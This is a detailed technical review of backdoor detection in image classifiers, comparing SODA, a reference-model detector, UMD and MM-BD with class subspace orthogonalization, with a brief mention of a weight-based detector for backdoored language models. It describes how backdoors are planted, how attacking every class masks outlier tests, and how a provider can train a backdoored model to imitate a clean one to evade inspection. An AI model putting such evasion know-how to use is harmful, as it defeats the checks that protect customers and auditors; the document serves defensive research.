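After the causality analysis was tested on models with a single backdoor, new models were trained in which all ten classes were targets. Each class was assigned a different category of images from outside the dataset. These models used either standard training or adversarial training with the larger limit, but not the smaller one. The last column of the table gives the probability that guessing by coin flip would do at least as well.

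| Training | Classes attacked | Youden's J | Correct verdicts (of 28) | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.07 | 15 | 43% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 1 | 0.14 | 16 | 29% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 1 | 0.64 | 23 | 0.05% |
| Standard | 10 | 0.14 | 16 | 29% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 10 | 0.21 | 17 | 17% |

SODA did clearly better than guessing in only one of the five tests, on the most robust models with a single backdoor. Berta and colleagues conclude that attacking all ten classes is "detrimental to SODA", because SODA looks for outliers over the classes. The results on the standard models don't support this. SODA was already close to guessing when those models had one backdoor, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and it got one more verdict right when they had ten.

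The evidence for the weakness therefore comes from the most robust models, where J fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Both tests used the same 14 clean models. If SODA ran with the same setting both times, its verdicts on those models should not have changed, so the six correct verdicts it lost must all have been on backdoored models.

The published scores also imply that SODA caught between nine and 14 of the models with one backdoor, and between three and eight of those with ten. It classified 23 models correctly in the first test, so it must have passed at least nine of the 14 clean models. If it passed exactly nine, it caught all 14 models with one backdoor and eight of those with ten. If it passed all 14 clean models, it caught nine with one backdoor and three with ten.

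A drop of six out of 14 is unlikely to be pure luck. If SODA were equally good at detecting both kinds of model, a drop at least this large would happen between 1% and 3% of the time, depending on how many false alarms it raised (one-sided Fisher's exact test). The evidence is decent but not overwhelming, especially as the starting score of 0.64 was the best of SODA's three results with single backdoors, so part of the drop could be a lucky score returning to normal.

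The backdoors with ten targets may also have been weaker. In the robust models, they worked 70% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was 80%. In the models with one target, the success rate was close to the accuracy. A weaker backdoor might be harder to detect even if the number of targets made no difference.

The backdoors did leave detectable traces, which SODA missed. The detector that Berta and colleagues propose compares the suspect model with reference models, and it made no mistakes on either set of ten-target models with four of the five kinds of test picture they tried.

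An equal shift in every class would give a J of about 0. A J of 0.21 is compatible with this, but 28 models are too few to estimate the true value precisely. It could be as high as about 0.5 (a one-sided 95% bound), in which case SODA would be weak against every-class backdoors but still somewhat useful. The shifts in real models are unlikely to be exactly equal, so some of the backdoors may still have stood out.

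Berta and colleagues ran SODA only on CIFAR-10, with one network design, so the direct evidence that every-class semantic backdoors defeat it is one comparison on one dataset. The theory and the experiments with Neural Cleanse make the result much more believable. But SODA's low scores with a single backdoor are arguably the bigger problem, because they show that it fails even with one odd class among clean ones, the situation Sun and colleagues designed it for.

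### Why SODA did so much worse than in its developers' tests

SODA made no mistakes on its developers' 21 networks, for a J of 1. The models or the way the two groups ran SODA must have differed.

Other detectors offer a clue. Converting the results that Sun and colleagues reported for their rivals into Youden's J allows a rough comparison.

| Detector | J on Sun and colleagues' networks | J in Berta and colleagues' tests with one backdoor |
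|---|---|---|
| SODA | 1.00 | 0.07 to 0.64 (CIFAR-10) |
| EX-RAY | 0.64 | 0.00 to 0.21 (Imagenette) |
| K-Arm | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.36 (CIFAR-10), 0.00 (Imagenette) |

EX-RAY also did much worse on Berta's models, although on a different dataset, and K-Arm did poorly in both sets of tests. This suggests that Berta's backdoors are harder to detect with such methods, and that SODA's low scores are not due only to someone running it badly.

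The two groups also planted their backdoors differently, with Sun and colleagues relabelling existing pictures and Berta and colleagues adding new ones. The size of the attack doesn't explain why backdoors from added pictures are harder to find. CIFAR-10 has only a few dozen green cars to relabel, whereas a broad category of CIFAR-100 adds 2,500 training pictures, half as many as the class they join. One would expect the larger attack to be easier to find.

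The competition between classes may matter more. A green car has wheels, windows and other features that normally raise the "car" logit. The network classifies it as a frog only if the "frog" logit is higher still, which probably takes strong and unusual connections between some neurons and the "frog" class. A flower looks like none of the ten classes, so no logit starts out much higher than the rest. A modest increase in the "truck" logit might be enough, and it might be spread over many neurons. The attributions SODA computes for that class would then be only slightly unusual. Neither group has tested this explanation, but it fits fairly well with the tendency of unfamiliar pictures in general to be classified as the attacked classes.

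SODA could also miss many of Berta's backdoors because they have no victim class. The published method doesn't require a victim class before it raises an alarm, but the program might, in which case these misses would be unrelated to the attributions.

Sun and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 was 88% accurate, and their two backdoored ones were 85% and 86% accurate. Berta's standard models averaged 94%, with no visible gap between clean and backdoored. A gap of two or three points is surprisingly large for a green-car backdoor, because green cars make up less than 0.1% of the test pictures, and getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The gap may be ordinary variation between training runs, or the way Sun and colleagues planted the backdoors may have disturbed their networks more broadly, which would make the backdoored ones easier to detect.

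SODA's score on single backdoors rose from 0.14 to 0.64 when Berta and colleagues doubled the adversarial limit, so training clearly affects it, but they don't say why. Perhaps a robust model can't rely on faint patterns in the pixels and has to use more of its neurons to recognise fruit, which would make the attacked class stand out. With only 28 models in each set, the real difference may also be smaller than it looks.

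SODA's settings are another possible cause. Its developers recommended settings based on their own networks, and a threshold that suits a model with 88% accuracy may not suit one with 94%. Berta and colleagues chose the best of the recommended settings but didn't search for new ones. Their detector sets its threshold using models trained with the same recipe as the suspect. SODA might have done better if it had also been tuned on such models, although a defender who has only the finished model couldn't do this.

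One could tell these explanations apart by planting green-car backdoors in models trained with Berta's recipe and running SODA on them. If SODA found the backdoors, the main problem would be the kind of backdoor, and if it missed them, the main problem would be the training or the settings. Neither group has reported such a test.

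## Detection by comparison with reference models

The detector that Berta and colleagues propose compares the whole suspect model with reference models, some clean and some backdoored, instead of looking for an odd class. The tester trains the reference models, so the attacker can't influence them and can't spoil the comparison by attacking every class.

This requires a tester, like the undercover consumer protection authority, that knows both the data and the training recipe (the network design and all the training settings).

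### From reference models to a verdict

The authority first trains equal numbers of clean and backdoored reference models, normally 14 of each in the experiments. For each backdoored model, it picks a class and adds images from outside the task. It doesn't know which backdoor the provider might have planted, so it doesn't try to copy it.

The next step is to measure how far apart two models are. The authority runs the same input through both and compares their lists of logits, z₁ and z₂, using the cosine distance:

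d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

Here z₁ · z₂ is the sum of the products of matching logits, and ‖z‖ is the length of a list of logits, which is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. Suppose a three-class model gives an input the logits 4, 1 and 0. A second model with logits 8, 2 and 0 is at distance 0 from the first, because doubling every logit doesn't change the direction of the list. A third model with logits 1, 4 and 0 is at distance 1 − 8/17, or 0.53, from the first.

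The authority repeats this for a set of inputs and takes the standard deviation of the distances, rather than their average, as the distance between the two models. Suppose two models differ by 0.10 on every one of 100 inputs, while another two differ by 0.05 on 90 inputs and by 0.55 on the other ten. The average is 0.10 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 0.15 in the second. The second case is roughly what one would expect from a backdoor that affects only a few inputs. Berta and colleagues chose the standard deviation because it worked well in their experiments, and don't give a reason why it should.

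The suspect model's score is the median of its distances from the clean reference models, so a high score means the suspect is unlike them. To set the threshold, the authority computes the same score for each reference model and picks the value that best separates the clean models from the backdoored ones, as measured by Youden's J. If the clean models score at most 0.14 and the backdoored ones at least 0.20, any threshold between those values gives a J of 1, and the rule sets the threshold at the midpoint, 0.17.

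The backdoored reference models only help set the threshold. The suspect model doesn't have to resemble any of them, so the authority doesn't need to guess the provider's backdoor.

### Making inputs that resemble the backdoor

The authority also has to decide which inputs to run through the models. Berta and colleagues tried five kinds: the training images, the test images, random noise, adversarial images and what they call inverted images. The adversarial images are test images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

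The authority can use inverted images to look for a backdoor without knowing what it is. If the provider has trained the model to label fruit as "horse", some pictures will strongly activate "horse" but look nothing like horses. The authority can search the suspect model for such pictures.

The search begins with a training image of some class y, say a horse. Let h be the list of activations that this image produces in the last hidden layer. The program looks for another list, ĥ, that minimises

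0.1 · cos(h, ĥ) − p_y(ĥ)

where cos is the cosine similarity (1 for lists that point the same way) and p_y is the probability the model gives to "horse". The second term matters more, because its weight is ten times as large. Once the probability is close to 1, however, the program can only make further progress by reducing the resemblance to the real horse.

The result is a list of activations, but the authority needs a picture, so a second search looks for an image that produces similar activations and that the model confidently classifies as a horse. This search adjusts the weights of a small image-generating network instead of the pixels directly, which tends to produce more realistic pictures. The authority makes ten pictures for each class and discards any to which the model gives a probability below 50%.

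Berta and colleagues show results for a model whose "horse" class also contained fruit and vegetables. The pictures generated for "horse" look like fruit. A clean model has not learned to associate fruit with horses, so it gives these pictures quite different logits, and the distance between the two models is large. This is only one example, and other backdoors may not produce such recognisable pictures.

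The search also finds strange pictures in a clean model, since every model assigns some unfamiliar inputs to a class with high confidence. Two clean models may well disagree about these pictures, which could be why inverted images did slightly worse than ordinary test images at detecting ordinary backdoors.

### Why attacking every class makes detection easier

An outlier test compares a model's classes with each other, so each additional attacked class shifts the standard of comparison. Comparison with reference models uses a fixed standard, a set of clean models that the provider cannot change. With each extra backdoor, the suspect model can differ from them in another way.

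The results on the models with ten target classes fit this reasoning. J was 1.00 with four of the five kinds of input, under both standard and adversarial training. The fifth, random noise, gave 0.79 and 0.86. With a single backdoor, the standard models reached at most 0.86. SODA scored 0.14 and 0.21 on the same ten-target models.

A perfect score on 28 models is still compatible with a true J as low as 0.80 (one-sided 95% bound). The test was a little easier than a real inspection, because the backdoored reference models had ten targets too. An authority that had prepared for single backdoors would use a lower threshold. It would presumably still detect the ten-target models, which should lie even further from the clean ones, but Berta and colleagues don't report this test.

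In principle, the step that uses the standard deviation of the distances has the same weakness as the outlier test. It would miss a backdoor that increased the suspect's distance by the same amount on every input, because that leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The ten-target models evidently didn't behave like this. An authority could guard against such a backdoor by also checking the average distance.

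### Results with a single backdoor

Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in a set as the suspect in turn and used the other 27 as reference models. The table gives Youden's J for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with standard training and with adversarial training at two limits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
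|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Reference models, adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Reference models, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reference models, training images | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Reference models, random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
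| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SCALE-UP (best of three versions) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| EX-RAY (best of two versions) | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |

A detector with a J of 0.86 classifies 26 of the 28 models correctly, only two fewer than a detector with a J of 1.00. The gap between the reference-model detector and most of the other detectors is far larger.

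Ordinary test images work surprisingly well, given that they contain no triggers. A backdoor of this kind evidently changes the logits on normal images too, even when the model still classifies them correctly. Random noise also works better than one might expect. Many of the backdoored models tend to assign unfamiliar images to the attacked class, and noise is highly unfamiliar.

The comparison with other methods is uneven because K-Arm, EX-RAY and DFTND don't use reference models, so they had much less information. DFTND checks whether the change that pushes one picture into a class resembles the change that pushes many pictures there, which would suggest a shortcut. It classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean, with a highest score of 14.22 against a threshold of 100. SCALE-UP looks for inputs whose classification stays the same when their pixel values are scaled. Berta and colleagues adapted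 it to judge whole models and set its threshold on the same models they then scored. Even with this advantage, it never did better than 0.50.

The most informative comparison is with ModelDiff, a method for recognising reused models that measures how strongly each model's output reacts to small adversarial changes in a set of inputs. Berta and colleagues used it as the distance in their own procedure, with the same reference models. On CIFAR-10 it came within two models of their best result in every set, which suggests that most of the advantage over K-Arm comes from having reference models at all. On Imagenette it fell well behind, so the choice of distance matters there.

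### Faces, dogs and other networks

The results are less consistent on other data. Berta and colleagues also used Imagewoof, a subset of ImageNet with ten dog breeds, and images of 100 people from the face collection VGGFace2. The backdoor in each face model made it recognise an extra person as one of the 100. They also trained three other network designs on CIFAR-10: a wider ResNet, the newer convolutional design ConvNeXt V2, and a vision transformer (ViT). They used standard training for all these models.

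| Inputs | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 | WideResNet | ConvNeXt V2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial images | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Inverted images | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Berta and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of dataset, since some kind of input works reasonably well on each one. That conclusion is generous, because the best input differs between dogs and faces, and an authority would have to find out which one to use. It could test all five kinds on its own reference models, but picking the best of five scores from 28 models will make the method look somewhat better than it is.

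The inverted images, which they recommend overall, do barely better than guessing on the faces. They suspect that the lack of adversarial training is the cause. The number of classes may also contribute. With ten pictures per class and 100 classes, only 1% of the pictures come from the attacked class, compared with 10% when there are ten classes. In the earlier example with distances of 0.05 and 0.55, this would reduce the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.05, and ordinary differences between clean models could easily hide a signal of that size. The backdoor is also subtler, because an additional face resembles the other faces much more than a flower resembles a truck.

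None of these experiments used relabelled images. A few dozen relabelled green cars would probably change a model much less than 2,500 added pictures of flowers, and might leave it within the normal range of clean models. The inverted images could still help, because a search for unusual "frogs" might find something like a green car, but this is untested.

### A provider who knows the method

Berta and colleagues also considered a provider who knows exactly how the authority will test the model. Such a provider can train the backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images while learning the backdoor. When they trained models with different degrees of emphasis on imitation, more emphasis made the backdoor harder to detect but also less reliable, and in some models the backdoor hardly worked.

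The provider had made the model behave normally on ordinary images, so tests on them became less informative. The inverted images come from parts of the model's behaviour that the imitation didn't cover, and they gave the most stable results, especially against the best-hidden backdoors. Simpler ways of generating them did worse at almost every level of imitation. The inverted images usually still worked when the authority had set its threshold using only ordinary backdoored models.

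The most realistic test mixed both kinds of provider. The authority had 180 reference models, half of them clean, and had to judge 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models. Ten of the backdoored models were ordinary and 15 came from a provider trying to avoid detection. J was 0.72 with inverted images (43 of 50 verdicts correct) and 0.48 with test images. Universal Litmus Patterns, a detector that learns from a large collection of clean and backdoored models, reached 0.28 with the same 180 reference models. K-Arm scored 0.00 and EX-RAY at most 0.08.

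The extra reference models made little difference. With random selections of 28 of the 180 models, the average J was still 0.68. In a separate experiment, adding models helped only when the authority started with very few.

The score of 0.72 is a better guide to performance in practice than the perfect scores in the earlier tables, although it is based on 50 models, so the true value could be as low as about 0.5. It also depends on the one evasion strategy the researchers thought of, and they acknowledge that a provider might find a better one.

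### Were the settings fitted to the test models?

Berta and colleagues chose their settings by trying all 100 combinations of five kinds of input, five distances for single inputs and four ways of combining them. They ran these on four of the six sets of models in the main results, then reported results for the chosen settings on the same four sets. With only 28 models per set, some of the 100 combinations would look good by luck.

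Backdoor detectors can do poorly on models other than those they were developed on, which is a well-known problem. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how evaluators ran detectors submitted in one round of the TrojAI programme on models from other rounds. One team's detector did well on models from its own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's early submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on unseen models from the same round.

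The CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 4/255 and the Imagenette models with a limit of 8/255 were not used to choose the settings. With test images, the average J was 0.93 on these two sets and 0.93 on the other four. With inverted images, it was 0.86 on these two sets and 0.84 on the other four. There is no sign that the choice of settings inflated the main results.

That is reassuring, but the two sets used the same images and network design as the others. Results were mixed on the dogs, the faces and the other networks, which are a harder test of whether the settings carry over. As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a test of the method, so all the evidence comes from its developers.

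### Cost and false accusations

Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about a hundred times as much compute as training a single model. In adversarial training, each step of the search for a harmful change takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step, so a three-step search makes training about four times as expensive computationally. Training 28 such models therefore takes about 112 times as much compute as training one ordinary model, which is close to their estimate. With the ten-step search they used for the larger limit, the multiple would be about 300.

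The authority needs to train the reference models and set the threshold only once, and can reduce the computation by choosing a small network and a small dataset. It can then reuse the models and the threshold for any number of providers, as long as the test task stays secret. Secrecy matters because a provider who recognises the order as a test can deliver a clean model.

False alarms are a more awkward problem, because a high score shows only that the suspect differs from the clean models, and a backdoor is just one possible reason. Berta and colleagues note that a provider who saves money by training for fewer passes than agreed, or who follows the instructions carelessly, could easily be flagged. They argue that this isn't necessarily a flaw, since such practices also harm customers. Still, an authority needs to rule out these explanations before accusing a company of planting a backdoor.

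In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a detector for language models that measures how a suspect's weights differ from those of clean reference models. The detector flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe didn't match that of the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still found every backdoor. The cosine distance already ignores differences in the overall scale of the logits, but poor training can change a model in many other ways.

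The detector can flag even an honest provider who follows the recipe. Suppose that 2 out of 100 providers plant backdoors and that the detector flags one clean model in 14, which would be typical of a J of 0.86 with one false alarm and one miss. The authority would accuse about seven honest providers along with the two dishonest ones. It could raise the threshold to protect honest providers, but with only 14 clean reference models it can't estimate a false-alarm rate much below 7%. Ordering a second model from each flagged provider would probably be a better safeguard.

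### Repeating the training exactly

An authority that could repeat the training and get identical weights wouldn't need a statistical comparison. Berta and colleagues assume that it can't do this cheaply. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, and the tiny rounding differences build up and produce different models.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can reproduce a provider's training run on a different GPU despite hardware nondeterminism. The provider calculates with extra precision, rounds the result after every layer, and records the rounding direction when the choice was close. The auditor then follows that record. Both store fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals, so if their results differ, they can find the point in training where they first diverged.

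Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with three types of GPU produced identical weights every time. The audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal training, which is far less time than training a set of reference models. However, the rounding record takes up more than 90 megabytes per training step, or more than 7 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes through the data.

The provider also has to cooperate from the start by training in this way and handing over the record. A secret shopper can't ask for this without arousing suspicion, unless the service offers it to every customer. If the service did, ordinary customers could have their own models audited, whereas the authority's test only shows how the provider handled the authority's order.

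In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) aim to remove the need for cooperation. They worked out how several NVIDIA GPUs round and add numbers during matrix multiplication, and wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications. The provider can train as usual, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU it used. But the program doesn't yet handle convolutions, which make up most of the computation in a ResNet, and they haven't reproduced a complete training run. So the assumption that an outsider can't cheaply repeat the training still holds for these image classifiers, though it may not for much longer.

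### Who can use the method

The reference-model detector suits a regulator or a large organisation that wants to check a training service. The tester must be able to specify the task, train dozens of models and read the logits of the model it receives. It also needs access to the model's weights for the inverted images.

An ordinary customer of the same service may have the data and the recipe, but someone who can afford to train 28 reference models doesn't need to pay a provider to train one. Outsiders also can't use the method to check a model that a company has trained on its own private data, because they can't train matching clean models without that data. Berta and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

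The largest group this method leaves out is people who download a finished model, because they usually have neither the full training data nor the exact training procedure. Reference models trained on similar data would differ from the download for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so exceeding the threshold would be weak evidence of one. SODA is meant for these users.

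## Detection within one model when several classes may be attacked

People who download a finished model usually have little else to test it with, except perhaps a few clean pictures of each class. If several classes are targets, an outlier test over the classes can miss them all, because the attacked classes mask one another. A defender can instead test each class against a fixed threshold, or compare pairs of classes, since most pairs can stay clean even when every class is a target.

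### A fixed threshold for each class

The slight pixel changes that fool even a clean model usually have to be tailored to each image, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on many images. The detector in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* uses this difference to judge each class separately.

Suppose a model classifies pictures as cats or dogs, and the defender wants to know whether "dog" is a target class. The defender takes a cat picture, searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify it as "dog", and applies the same change to the other cat pictures. A new random starting point can lead to a different change, so the defender repeats these steps until four rounds in a row flip no additional cat pictures to "dog". The picture's score is the share of the other cat pictures that at least one of these changes flipped. The expected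 transferability is the average score over all the cat pictures, and the detector flags "dog" if this average is above 1/2.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. Take two cats at random, and let p be the chance that a change found for one also works on the other. Let M be the chance that this happens in both directions, and N the chance that it happens in neither. The chance that it happens in at least one direction is 1 − N. It is also 2p − M, because adding up the two directions counts the mutual cases twice. Therefore

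p = 1/2 + (M − N) / 2

and p is the expected transferability. This holds for any model, clean or not. The score is above 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more likely than no transfer at all.

The claim that a clean class must score below 1/2 doesn't follow logically, and the researchers support it mainly by observation. They took 50 pairs of pictures from each of six clean models and found that, for most pairs, a single change that fooled the model on both pictures had to be larger than the change either one needed alone.

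They also prove the bound for a simplified case, in which each class lies in its own subspace and the classifier picks the nearer one. A change found for a point c then works on another point only if that point lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to c. Two different points can't each lie inside the other's sphere, so M is zero and the score can't exceed 1/2.

For a target class, they prove that the score is 1 if the trigger works on every picture and is no larger than the search's tolerance, which is how far the change the search finds may exceed the smallest possible one. But they also prove that M approaches zero as the tolerance shrinks, even for target classes. A perfect search could therefore never give a target class a score above 1/2, because it would find a change just large enough for one picture and too small for any that needed slightly more. The test relies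 on the search overshooting a little, as real searches do.

The detector worked well on two-class models built from six image datasets, using 20 clean pictures per class. In 170 of the models, both classes were targets, each with its own artificial trigger, and the detector identified both in 163. An outlier test can never flag a two-class model. The detector also raised false alarms on 14 of 145 clean models, all when searching for a pasted patch. The researchers suspect that some classes have a distinctive feature that fits into a small patch and works on many pictures.

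With more than two classes, the detector pools all the classes except the one it is testing. It flagged all ten five-class models that had two targets each, while a MAD-based outlier test using the same trigger search flagged two. On the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets, the highest class score was at least 0.65 in nine attacked models and at most 0.27 in three clean ones. But none of these models had more than three targets.

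The pooling would probably cause problems with an all-to-all attack, which the researchers didn't test. If one trigger sends each of ten classes to a different target, only one of the nine pooled classes goes to "truck". Even a perfectly recovered trigger would make the model classify only about a ninth of the pooled pictures as trucks, so the score would be far below 1/2. A detector for such attacks has to look at pairs of classes.

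### How UMD compares pairs of classes

Xiang and colleagues designed UMD for attacks in which a single trigger can send different classes to different targets. Each source class can have only one target under a single trigger, so even an all-to-all attack on a ten-class model leaves 80 of the 90 source-target pairs clean for comparison. The defender doesn't know which pairs are clean, and some clean pairs naturally have small triggers, so UMD has to pick out the suspicious pairs before it compares trigger sizes.

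It begins with trigger inversion for every pair of source and target classes. Using 10 or 20 clean pictures per class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model classify about 90% of the source-class pictures as the target class. It runs one search for changes added to the pixel values and another for pasted patches.

UMD then measures how well each trigger works on the other pairs. The transferability from pair a to pair b is

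T(a → b) = share of b's source pictures that a's trigger sends to b's target class

Suppose the attacker's trigger is a white square that makes the model classify cats as dogs and ships as trucks. The search on cats and dogs will probably find something like the white square. If the defender pastes the result onto ships, the model will classify them as trucks, so the transferability is high. A change that only makes cats look more like dogs is unlikely to make the model classify ships as trucks. With 90 class pairs, there are 90 × 89, or 8,010, transferability values.

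Xiang and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case where the attack succeeds perfectly and the search finds the best possible trigger, a trigger recovered from one backdoored pair works at least as well on another backdoored pair as on a clean pair. The theorem allows ties, and it doesn't rule out high transferability between two clean pairs. It supports grouping pairs by transferability, but gives no threshold for declaring a backdoor.

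The next step is to find a cluster of pairs whose triggers work on one another. UMD starts with the two pairs that have the highest transferability and adds one pair at a time, never using the same source class twice. It keeps the cluster with the highest value of

lowest average transferability between any member and the other members − highest average transferability from the cluster to any outside pair

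If the lowest average inside the cluster is 0.9 and the highest average to an outside pair is 0.2, the value is 0.7. Adding a clean pair whose average with the other members is 0.1 would lower it to about −0.1. The subtraction also makes UMD less likely to stop too early, because a backdoored pair left outside would have high transferability from the cluster. Without the subtraction, UMD would tend to select only the two pairs with the highest mutual transferability.

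UMD always finds some cluster, even in a clean model, so it finally tests whether the cluster's triggers are abnormally small. It takes the reciprocal of each trigger's size, which turns small triggers into large values, and computes

r = (median inside the cluster − median outside) / (1.4826 × MAD outside)

Suppose the reciprocals have a median of 0.25 inside the cluster and 0.10 outside, and the MAD outside is 0.02. Then r is about 5.1. With 80 pairs outside the cluster, the threshold for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate is about 3.2, so UMD would flag the model. Because r uses the cluster's median, one clean pair with a naturally small trigger is not enough to cause an alarm.

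### UMD's results

Xiang and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of dataset, attack and trigger. The two triggers were a faint X across the image and a small patch. The table gives the percentage of models that UMD classified correctly. In the middle rows, the numbers of source classes are in brackets, and each source class had its own target.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
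|---|---|---|---|
| All classes to one target | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Fewest source classes (2, 20, 3) | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| More source classes (5, 30, 5) | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Most source classes (8, 40, 8) | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| All-to-all | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| None (clean models) | 90 | 90 | 80 |

UMD detected 49 of the 50 all-to-all attacks, although those on Imagenette used only the faint X because the patch attack mostly failed there. Neural Cleanse detected 30%, 35% and 15% of them on the three datasets. Combining UMD's detection rates with its results on clean models gives a Youden's J of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. UMD wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%, against a target of 5%, though there were only ten clean models per dataset.

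With the clustering, Xiang and colleagues' detector raised a false alarm on one of ten clean CIFAR-10 models. It raised false alarms on six when they instead used transferability only as a second check on pairs that a plain outlier test had flagged.

UMD can also identify the attacked pairs. In the all-to-all attacks it detected, it found 98% of the pairs on CIFAR-10 and 86% on the traffic signs, but only 65% on Imagenette. A defender who repaired only the pairs UMD found could leave about a third of the Imagenette pairs untreated. The analysis took about 20 minutes per CIFAR-10 model and more than four hours per Imagenette model on one graphics card.

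Xiang and colleagues also tested attacks with three separate triggers, each sending all classes to its own target. They extended UMD to look for several clusters. The extended version flagged all ten models and found 28 of the 30 triggers. Such an attack uses 27 of the 90 class pairs, so most pairs remain clean.

If an attacker did this for all ten classes, all 90 pairs would have a backdoor. UMD would have no clean pairs for comparison, and the attacked pairs could mask one another just as attacked classes do. Its good results on all-to-all attacks depend on one trigger having at most one target for each source class, so they don't extend to every way of attacking all the classes.

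### Suppressing a class's own features

UMD and the expected-transferability test both look for small changes to existing pictures. MM-BD instead scores each class by the widest margin its logit can reach over the others. It needs no clean pictures and places no limit on the trigger's size. It relies on the model overfitting to the trigger, which can produce an unusually wide margin no matter how the attacker inserted the trigger.

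A class with very distinctive natural features can also have a wide margin. Natural features contribute to every class's score, but the trigger contributes only to the target class's. Yang, Miller and Kesidis therefore suppress each class's natural features during the search, which they call class subspace orthogonalization (CSO).

Yang and colleagues derive the idea for a linear classifier. Let y be a feature vector and w_k the weight vector of class k, so that the class's logit is w_k · y. If a detector scores class k only by its largest logit over all vectors y of length 1, the score is the length of w_k.

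They assume that a clean class's weights are a sum of positive multiples of its own training examples:

w_k = γ_1 · y_1 + γ_2 · y_2 + …

Suppose the search can use only lists y perpendicular to all of these examples. Then every product y_i · y is zero, so w_k · y is also zero, and the clean class scores 0 however distinctive it is.

The weights of the target class t contain an extra term, α · b, where b is a poisoned example. Part of b comes from the trigger and from another class, so b generally isn't a combination of the target's own examples. The perpendicular restriction removes the natural part of the weights but leaves the part of α · b that is perpendicular to the examples. The target's score is the length of this remaining part, which is positive.

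Suppose a clean class has weights (5, 0, 0), and its examples all lie along the first axis. The target class has weights (0, 4, 2), with its natural examples along the second axis and the trigger along the third. Without the restriction, the clean class scores 5 and the target 4.5, so the target doesn't stand out. With the restriction, the clean class scores 0 and the target 2.

In a neural network, CSO uses a softer version of this restriction. From about ten clean images per class, it learns which activations in the last convolutional layer identify that class. When the search produces an input with similar activations, CSO subtracts a penalty from the margin. The penalty counts only positive similarity, so the search can still use features that point away from the class's own.

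The table shows the effect on attacks that make a model misclassify images from one CIFAR-10 class as one target class, with ten models per attack and five runs on each model. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target. In the mixed-label attacks, the attacker also adds the trigger to pictures from other classes but leaves their labels correct, which teaches the model to respond to the trigger only in pictures from the source class.

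| Trigger | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO | MM-BD, mixed labels | MM-BD with CSO, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 66% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Chessboard pattern | 32% | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% | 12% | 78% |

CSO also raised the share of clean models correctly identified from 86% to 96%. The attacks were deliberately weak, so the results for MM-BD alone are lower than in its developers' tests. BadNets, for instance, poisoned only 0.1% of the training images. Some attacks remained hard to detect. The detection rate for one that slightly warps the image rose from 0% to only 20%.

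CSO changes the scores but still uses an outlier test over the classes to make the decision. In all of the experiments, the attacked models had only one target class, even when one attack used ten different triggers. CSO could make masking less likely by removing natural differences between classes, but if every class had a backdoor of similar strength, all the scores would stay positive and none would necessarily stand out.

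### Could CSO work with a fixed threshold?

The linear derivation suggests that a defender could instead flag any class whose score is clearly above 0, because a clean class scores 0 whatever the attacker does to the other classes. If all ten classes had backdoors, all ten would be flagged. Yang and colleagues don't test this inference.

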